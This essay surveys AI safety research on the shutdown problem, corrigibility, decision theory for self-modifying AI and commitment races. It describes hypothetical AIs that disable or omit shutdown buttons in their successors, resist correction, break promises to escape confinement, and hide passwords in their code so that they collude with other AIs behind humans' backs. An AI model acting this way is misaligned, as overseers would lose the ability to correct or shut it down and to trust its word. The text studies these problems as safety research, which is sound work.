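| Machinery ignores the button | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The correction compensates the agent in full for the disaster, so the agent prefers machinery that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving and however great the harm. Building the button into a successor takes some effort, and the agent is indifferent to the button, so it leaves the button out. For the same reason, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to keep its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its own code.

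A second failure involves decision theory. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it can expect 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. E(U_N | not pressed) therefore rises to 10, so the agent builds the arm.

Soares and colleagues note the resemblance to evidential decision theory (EDT), which critics accuse of "managing the news". They suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might remove the incentive to build the arm, since the arm doesn't affect the coin. The choice of decision theory could therefore affect whether an off switch works as intended, even if the goals stay the same.

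They think the problem with successors is harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else doesn't work either, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Even with a good rule for combining the two utility functions, someone would still have to define a safe shutdown, since stopping every crane at once, for example, could endanger the people underneath.

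### Incomplete preferences and a divided agent

Thornley's proposal uses the preferential gaps from his argument about coherence theorems. *The shutdown problem* concerns how to design a useful agent that leaves its shutdown button working and under human control. Thornley proposes giving the agent no preference between shutting down sooner and later, while it would still prefer better results to worse ones when the time of shutdown was the same. Because this is a gap and not indifference, a small bonus for a later shutdown would not make the agent prefer it.

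Such an agent would have some reason to stay as it is. Suppose it would lose 1 unit by disabling the shutdown button. For any given shutdown time, it would end up with 1 unit less than if it hadn't disabled the button, so it would leave the button alone. For the same reason, it wouldn't turn itself into an agent that would disable the button.

Successors are again a problem, because if the agent could save 1 unit by leaving the shutdown code out of a successor, the same comparison would seem to favour leaving it out. Having no reason to resist the button doesn't give the agent a reason to use resources to keep it effective. Its preferences seem reflectively consistent in this respect, but not reflectively stable.

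Thornley's rule for avoiding exploitation might also weaken the gaps. Suppose the agent turns down a plan worth 10 that ends in an early shutdown and chooses one worth 5 that ends in a late shutdown. It can later switch to an early shutdown worth 9. That option is strictly worse than the plan it turned down, so the rule requires the agent to refuse. The agent now behaves as if it wanted to stay on. Even if most of the gaps stayed open for a very long time, one closing in the wrong place could be enough to cause trouble with a shutdown button.

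*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* divides the AI into two subagents that must agree on every action. One pursues the AI's goal before the shutdown button is pressed, and the other pursues its goal afterwards. The second subagent is meant to keep the AI's options open. If the first wanted to build child agents that would resist shutdown, the second could veto them, and it would receive no compensation for giving way. This addresses the problem with the heavy machinery more directly than indifference does. But the subagents might agree to replace their arrangement with one they both preferred, which might not include a veto. So a proof that the arrangement works would have to cover the rewrites they could agree on.

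### Can an AI trust the people who correct it?

Demski and colleagues treat corrigibility as the same kind of trust that their tiling theorems require an AI to have in its later self, but directed at a human. A corrigible AI lets a person decide whether to change it or shut it down, without trying to prevent the change, encourage it or influence it in any other way.

A simple case shows when an AI might have such trust. Suppose it gives its plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and believes that its programmers can tell which is true. Going ahead without them has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Letting them stop a bad plan raises that to 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the AI has good reason to leave the button alone.

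Now suppose the AI is 99.9% confident that the plan is good and thinks the programmers stop 5% of good plans by mistake. Going ahead without them is worth 9.98. Deferring to them is worth about 9.49, even if they catch every bad plan. The AI no longer trusts them, which would be right if its confidence were justified.

An error in the AI's idea of what people want could also make it this confident. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that is uncertain what satisfies people but certain that it should maximise their internal satisfaction. Its programmers assume they can always stop it by telling it they are unhappy. Instead, it studies whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and resists when they try to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

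Trust is easier to arrange between an AI's earlier and later selves than between humans and AI systems. In the tiling theorems, the two selves share a utility function and a prior, while humans and AI systems may share neither. Demski and colleagues say that these theorems are still a long way from giving practical advice about trust between humans and AI. For now, their framing mainly clarifies that designers need an AI that is willing to let people correct it even when it expects, by its own standards, that the correction will be a mistake.

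### Who should choose permanent goals?

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, objects to building a predictable AI with Friendly goals that never decay, whether or not it is possible. He criticizes coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people were more intelligent and better able to agree. Cortese argues that it is wrong to create any agent that decides humanity's fate. Even if the agent has good intentions, he says, giving one agent all control over people's lives is undemocratic and conflicts with the human desire for self-determination.

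A defender of fixed goals could reply that permanent goals don't have to lead to permanent outcomes. An AI could have the stable goal of leaving important decisions to people, and it would keep that goal for the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill. An equally powerful AI whose goals kept changing would still decide humanity's fate, and people would have less idea what to expect.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody has to choose the permanent goals, including what counts as an important decision and whose wishes to respect. If the AI can rewrite itself but nobody else can change it, the choices of a few designers will bind people who had no say in them. Corrigibility would leave the choice of goals open for longer but give more power to whoever can correct the AI.

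Cortese also thinks that permanent goals would wrong the AI itself, because any self-modifying agent wants above all to determine its own life. The argument for goal preservation gives us reason to doubt that claim about what agents want. A paperclip maximiser wants control over itself only because control helps it make paperclips, and it would refuse a chance to stop wanting them. Cortese's objection would be stronger if an AI had a separate desire to choose its own values, or if designers forced goals on a mind that already had different ones.

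Cortese proposes instead to prevent any one agent from becoming far more intelligent than the rest. Before each round of self-improvement, the seed AI would have to raise human intelligence to the level it was about to reach, and a test would check that the two were roughly equal. He believes the AI would then not need a utility function that stays the same through repeated rewriting. But it would have to raise human intelligence before every round, even when skipping this step would let it improve faster, so it would still need to keep at least one goal through all of its rewrites.

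## Can designers leave decision theory to the AI?

Designers could plausibly leave decision theory to an AI that did a limited job and couldn't freely rewrite itself. Leaving it to a seed AI that will go on to control the future would be much riskier, because the AI might settle on a theory its designers would reject, or bind itself permanently before it found a better one.

The case for leaving decision theory to the AI is that designers of a seed AI already expect most of its first components to be flawed, and rely on the AI to find and replace them. One participant in a LessWrong discussion asked why decision theory should be different. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had noticed that a bad decision theory lets others exploit an agent and stops it from cooperating with distant superintelligences. An early seed AI could notice the same problems, find the best solution and install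 it.

Yudkowsky argues that decision theory has more than one fixed point. An AI that starts with CDT adopts Son-of-CDT, but it still pays in Retro Blackmail and sees nothing to fix. An AI could even start with a theory so bad that it wrongly concludes the theory is the best one available.

Leaving decision theory to the AI could also make its behavior harder to predict. Suppose part of an AI searches for useful programs and stops after 100 steps, and its designers have proved that a search of that length can't find a program that takes over the whole system. If longer searches give better results, the AI has a reason to raise the limit, and the proof would no longer apply if it did. An AI that replaced its decision theory could undermine many such proofs at once. This gives designers a reason to want a theory the AI will keep, or to stop it from rewriting itself, but it doesn't show that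 they need the correct theory.

### The ultimatum game

In 2018, the AI researcher Michael Cohen told Yudkowsky he was more than 99% confident that a superintelligent AI that had Friendly goals and used CDT would lead to a good outcome for humanity. He knew the AI would soon stop using CDT, but he would trust any agent it chose to hand control to. He thought researchers should spend less time on decision theory and more on problems such as tying an AI's goals to things in the world.

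Yudkowsky replied with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Suppose a CDT agent makes the proposal, and the other player follows a logical decision theory and will refuse any offer below $9.99. The CDT agent does best by offering $9.99 and keeping one cent, because a lower offer would leave it with nothing.

Cohen asked whether the CDT agent could replace itself with something less exploitable before any such opponent existed. Suppose it can build either a stubborn successor, which never offers more than $5, or a yielding one, which offers whatever it takes to get a deal. The responder may have a fixed policy of refusing less than $9.99 from any successor, or it may study the successor first and take the most it can get. The payoffs are (the successor's first):

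| | Responder has a fixed policy | Responder adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn successor | $0, $0 | $5, $5 |
| Yielding successor | $0.01, $9.99 | $0.01, $9.99 |

If the CDT agent expects the responder to adapt, it will build the stubborn successor. But according to Yudkowsky, the responder can simulate the CDT agent and see that it would give in to a fixed policy. The responder would therefore get $9.99 from a fixed policy and only $5 from adapting, so it chooses the fixed policy. The CDT agent foresees this and builds the yielding successor. It treats the responder's policy as something it can't control, although the responder chose that policy only because the CDT agent would give in.

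The CDT agent gains nothing by acting earlier. Son-of-CDT does well when its creation can affect the predictions made about it, but this responder has committed to the same policy whichever successor the CDT agent builds. An agent with a logical decision theory could do better in the CDT agent's position. If it would build the stubborn successor whatever the responder's policy, the responder could foresee that and would gain nothing by fixing its policy.

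Cohen also argued that the first superintelligence might never meet such an opponent, because it could gain a decisive advantage and prevent anyone from building a rival. He thought people would be safe only if it could do this anyway, so a better decision theory would add nothing. This is a good reply for rivals on Earth, if the AI doesn't make a bad commitment first. But the AI couldn't prevent rivals from arising in places it can't reach.

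In a separate debate, one participant objected that a CDT agent and all its successors would miss out on cooperating with agents they have no causal contact with, and that most of the value an AI could create might depend on such cooperation. A defender of CDT replied that we should first avoid destroying this world, and that no choice can change mathematics. The first point is reasonable, but the second doesn't answer the objection, because supporters of logical decision theories don't think they can change mathematics either. They think their choices are the outputs of a computation that may also run elsewhere.

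The researcher Linda Linsefors pointed out that the responder has to know where its opponent came from, so a successor that hid its origin might escape exploitation. Suppose every agent that didn't come from CDT is stubborn, and the responder thinks its opponent is the yielding kind with probability *p*. Insisting on $9.99 is then worth $9.99 × *p*, while accepting $5 is worth a certain $5. The successor is safe if it can keep *p* below about 50%. That might be possible for an AI that controls all the records of how it began, but it would be much harder if its designers have published their methods or other people have copies of its code. Concealment could also make it hard for the successor to prove to potential partners that it will keep an agreement.

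Cohen doubted that the responder could define "successor of a CDT agent". The term can't mean every agent that appears after a CDT agent has existed, he argued, because some past human has surely used CDT, and it would then cover everyone. He asked whether an AI with a logical decision theory would also get only one cent if its human creator had an ancestor who used CDT. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents tend to build, and is as well defined as CDT. Cohen replied that a CDT agent would build whatever did best against the opponents it expected, so if the responder treated some kind of agent fairly, the CDT agent would build that kind.

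Yudkowsky's argument requires the responder only to recognise when someone designed an agent in response to how the responder would treat it, not to judge agents by their ancestry. The responder could then refuse unfair splits to agents built to obtain them and still deal fairly with an AI regardless of its creator's ancestry. But it would need to know a lot about how each agent came to exist, which strengthens Linsefors's objection. The ultimatum game shows that a CDT agent's descendants can remain exploitable, but not that every powerful opponent could exploit them.

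Yudkowsky conceded that CDT might be adequate for a first AI that did one bounded task, such as preventing someone else from destroying the world with an unFriendly AI three months later. The AI would have to be limited to considering fairly probable things that were fairly near in space and time. It also couldn't be superintelligent in every field or free to rewrite itself, since it might then lose these limits. He considered CDT unsuitable for more ambitious projects such as coherent extrapolated volition, but thought nobody should attempt those with a first AI.

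Even for the limited system, he wanted designers to understand logical decision theories so they would know which kinds of thinking to restrict. He compared this to sorting algorithms. He would trust a programmer who understood quicksort but chose the simpler mergesort because it was easier to debug, and would have less trust in one who chose mergesort because it was the best algorithm they could understand.

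### Racing to commit

The responder in the ultimatum game wins by settling on a policy that its opponent then takes as given. If both sides try this, both can lose. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents that care only about the consequences of their actions might commit too early.

Such agents give in to credible threats because resisting would leave them worse off. For the same reason, they threaten others whenever they expect it to work. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver must swerve or crash. If both throw out their wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash.

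In *The Commitment Races problem*, whether an AI commits first depends on how much it has learned about the other agents when it chooses, which may have little to do with chronological order. An AI that predicts another's commitment before making its own has a reason to give way, even if the other AI doesn't exist yet. An AI therefore has an incentive to commit before thinking much about other agents, when it may also know too little to commit wisely. Adopting an updateless decision theory raises the stakes, because the agent in effect makes a great many commitments at once.

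Kokotajlo's example is a pair of AI systems that each rewrite themselves to punish bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose they have to share a region of space. The first AI can use only half of it, while the second can use all of it:

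| | First AI's share | Second AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The Nash solution gives the first AI everything it can use. The other solution gives each AI two thirds of its maximum. If the first AI insists on half the region and the second on two thirds, their demands add up to more than the whole region. Both have committed to fight anyone who asks for too much, so they go to war, although either division would have been better for both than war.

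Intelligence may not be enough for AI systems to foresee and avoid a disastrous war, as DiGiovanni (2023) explains in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. A war is worse for both sides than some agreement they could have made, but each side's strategy may still have been the best one given what it knew at the time.

Suppose two AI systems are dividing 10 units, and each can either commit to demanding 7 or stay flexible. Two flexible systems get 5 each, a committed system gets 7 and a flexible one gets 3 if they meet, and two committed systems get nothing. If *p* is the probability that the other system is flexible, committing yields an average of 7*p* and staying flexible yields 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 3. Committing is better if *p* is above 60%. If each system thinks there is an 80% chance that the other is flexible, both commit and get nothing.

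People seldom end up in such fights, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons AI systems might do so more often. An AI can alter its own code to make sure it keeps a vow of lifelong revenge, which a person can't do. Other agents may be able to read that code, which would make the threat credible. An AI may also be harder to retaliate against, or may care little about its reputation because it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. He isn't certain the problem is serious, but thinks it could matter even more than giving an AI the right values.

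Yudkowsky thinks that sane agents can avoid these races. If someone demanded $6 of the $10 and he thought $5 was fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then expect slightly less than $5, so they would gain nothing by demanding more. In the dispute over the region of space, the first AI could accept a demand for two thirds with a probability slightly below 3/4. The second AI would expect slightly less than half, and the two would make a deal almost three quarters of the time instead of always fighting.

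Dai has worked on the problem intermittently since 2009 and doubts that it has a solution of this kind. He doesn't know how to turn a rule for one game into a decision theory. The rule also works only on opponents who are still choosing what to demand. An agent that had already committed to demanding $6 would still demand it, and the players would sometimes get nothing.

Nobody has settled this dispute. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an AI could resist the pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and then claimed only that the method could stop slightly incompatible demands from leading to disaster.

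The ability to commit can also help. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) gives the example of an AI that promises to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other player has made the same promise. But the same ability could let two AI systems bind their successors to incompatible demands. Other researchers have suggested a compulsory delay before any commitment takes effect, so that each party can withdraw after seeing what the others have promised, although the delay might start new races.

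One participant in the debate would leave most bargaining strategy to more intelligent AI systems, but would first make sure that safeguards were in place. These would be something like safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. For instance, two AI systems might agree to let a simulated war decide the outcome if their demands clashed. This division of work is sensible because an AI can learn a better way to bargain later but may be unable to undo a commitment.

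### Doing philosophy before choosing a theory

Dai also wants the AI to solve decision theory, but not by applying whatever decision theory it starts with. Dai (2019) argues in *On the purposes of decision theory research* that any theory people devise may contain a flaw that others could exploit, or may make an AI bad at cooperating. He therefore thinks a superintelligent AI should work on philosophy first, and act on a particular theory only once its philosophical reasoning supports doing so.

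Dai compares solving decision theory directly to factoring a large number by hand. Looking for a factoring algorithm is easier, and working out how to do philosophy well may likewise be easier than solving decision theory. He also suspects that good philosophical method tolerates more error in its starting point than decision theory does. Humans don't seem to have a decision theory that would lead them to the correct one, but their way of doing philosophy may be good enough to improve itself.

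He describes two kinds of AI that could do this. A "black-box" system would use the minds of human philosophers without its designers understanding how philosophy works. The designers of a "white-box" system would have to understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm.

A commenter on Dai's post objected that using a safe AI to solve decision theory is circular, because we would need the solution to build a safe AI. Dai replied that he saw no feasible alternative if the world was going to build superintelligent AI at all. He argued that if AI accelerated everything except philosophy, philosophical progress would fall disastrously behind. He would prefer everyone to wait until they had studied the problems thoroughly, but he didn't expect them to wait.

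Another commenter asked how we could trust an AI to remove flaws from its decision theory if we couldn't check whether any remained. It might be enough for an AI to repair itself within a hundred years, as long as nobody exploited it before then. Dai answered that there is no formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and any definition might itself be flawed. Researchers could search for a very long time without ruling out another mistake.

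Yudkowsky raised a more basic difficulty in 2012. He argued that philosophical problems are hard because nobody knows which procedure would give the right answer. If we had the procedure, we could probably find the answer ourselves without much computing power. He asked readers to imagine someone claiming to have written a program that would solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of processor time. Designers who couldn't solve the problem themselves would have little reason to trust the program's output.

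This is a serious objection to a white-box system, because its designers would have to know what good philosophical reasoning is before they could write it down. The objection is weaker against a black-box system, which could use human judgement without a theory of it, as we all do. But such a system might copy human mistakes too. Dai notes that people give in even to empty threats, that governments often negotiate with terrorists, and that most philosophers seem inclined to take two boxes.

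Dai sees a serious risk that an AI might do philosophy badly. He worries less that it would choose CDT than that it would make a subtler error, such as spending too long simulating another agent, which would give that agent an incentive to accept only deals in its own favour. The AI could then lose a commitment race while it was still working out how to avoid one. Perhaps it could study bargaining in general and put off thinking about particular opponents, as Kokotajlo has suggested. But its designers would have to tell it to do this before it had worked out why, so they can't leave everything to the AI.

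### Trusting the AI's choice, or avoiding it

A critic of work on decision theory has argued that attention to successors is unnecessary. Suppose an agent, X, would replace itself with another, Son-of-X. If we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to replace itself, and if we don't trust them, we are already in trouble. The critic grants that a theory of Son-of-X may be obscure, since we have to work out what X would build before we can work out what its successor would do, but argues that this alone is no reason not to build X.

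The argument works if we trust X to make every kind of decision. But designers might have good reason to trust a CDT system to run a power station and no reason to trust its judgement about old predictions or distant copies. That judgement would partly determine its choice of successor, which would determine how every later decision was made. Limited trust therefore supports Yudkowsky's limited system better than an unrestricted one.

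Another researcher suggested applying corrigibility to decision theory. An AI designed this way would try to avoid actions that depended on a decision theory people might reject after reflection, and would help them work out which theory they accepted. The researcher had no opinion on whether this was more promising than the same approach to values.

Leaving decision theory to the AI would work well for most decisions, because the main theories usually agree. But the AI couldn't always avoid choosing between them. In Retro Blackmail, for example, it has to either install the patch or decline it. If there was time, it could ask people what to do, but that wouldn't protect it if the blackmailer could predict that they would tell it to pay.

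### What MIRI hoped to learn

MIRI's researchers have said that they studied decision theory to help them understand what an AI was doing, not to write the correct theory into one. They took the strange advice that CDT and EDT give in some problems as a sign that people didn't yet understand decisions very well, and they thought that clearing up this confusion would help. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, wasn't mainly worried that somebody would build CDT into an AI by mistake. He said it would be fine for an AI to learn good reasoning incidentally, as long as the system ended up safe and reliable and its designers could still understand the properties that made it so.

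MIRI compared decision theory to probability theory. Humans evolved the ability to reason about uncertainty before anyone understood probability theory. Engineers might also build such a reasoner by trial and error, but they would struggle to predict which designs would work or to diagnose failures. Soares similarly argued that knowing the law of gravity doesn't tell engineers how to build a rocket, but makes building one much easier.

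This answers the question from the LessWrong discussion differently. Even if an AI would eventually correct its own decision theory, its designers might need to understand decisions to tell whether it was correcting the theory or making it worse. The value of the research then depends on whether it applies to the systems people build.

One critic, a safety researcher, said that UDT and logical induction contribute very little to understanding game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, and expected the same to be true of the first powerful AI systems. He preferred to make those systems safe by other methods and then use them to help solve the foundational problems. Others replied that older theories of decisions, games and probability had a lot to do with how people built systems like AlphaGo, so newer theories might eventually be useful too. The critic's plan also leaves decision theory partly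 to AI, but the AI would not be much more capable than people, so people would have a better chance of checking its work.

### Cooperation that leaves people out

An AI with an excellent decision theory would still need good goals. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares (2022) argues that agents with logical decision theories cooperate only when doing so gets them more of what they want. He thinks people misunderstand these theories when they hope that, because such agents are good at cooperating, even an AI with bad goals would leave humanity a few stars. If Newcomb's first box were full no matter what the agent was going to do, such an agent would take both boxes. It would also defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, unless it expected to meet many other agents that would treat it worse for defecting.

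Suppose people have locked a paperclip maximiser in a box and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. Soares expects the AI would get past them anyway, but sets this aside to examine the deal. Let *h* be the probability that people would release the AI if it would keep its promise, and *t* the probability that they would release it if it would break it. Keeping the promise is worth *h* ÷ 2 to the AI and breaking it is worth *t*, so the AI has a reason to be honest only if *h* is more than twice *t*.

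People who only partly understood the AI might guess that it had a 50% chance of keeping its word, and so expect a quarter of the universe, which might sound better than their other options. But they would make the same guess about a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so *h* and *t* would be equal, and the AI would get twice as much by breaking its promise.

Two AI systems might be able to make the deal that people couldn't. Soares imagines the paperclip maximiser adding parts to its mind that are too complicated for humans to follow, and hiding a password in them. An alien superintelligence can read those parts and see that the AI will cooperate with anyone who can find the password. The two then cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, while the AI defects against the humans. If AI systems converged on logical decision theories, they might therefore make many profitable agreements with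 one another without sharing any of the gains with us.

Soares thinks that even one star system would be too much to expect. The AI would need to be extremely confident that people couldn't tell whether it would keep its promise, but he estimates that this would take only about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, or odds of roughly 4 × 10²² to one. He thinks a superintelligence could get that evidence by studying how humans work. One critic accepts his argument about large shares of the universe but not about tiny ones, and asks whether other versions of humanity, in quantum branches where people built a Friendly AI, might trade with the AI to get it to spare us. Soares allows that friendly aliens might trade with it for stored scans of human brains and give those people somewhere to live. We would then survive because the aliens were kind, and the AI would have made the trade only to get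 more paperclips.

He also doubts that people would ever need to make such a bargain themselves. They would have to understand the AI's mind in great detail to confirm that it would keep its word and that its idea of a good future matched theirs. People who could do that, he argues, could more easily build a Friendly AI.
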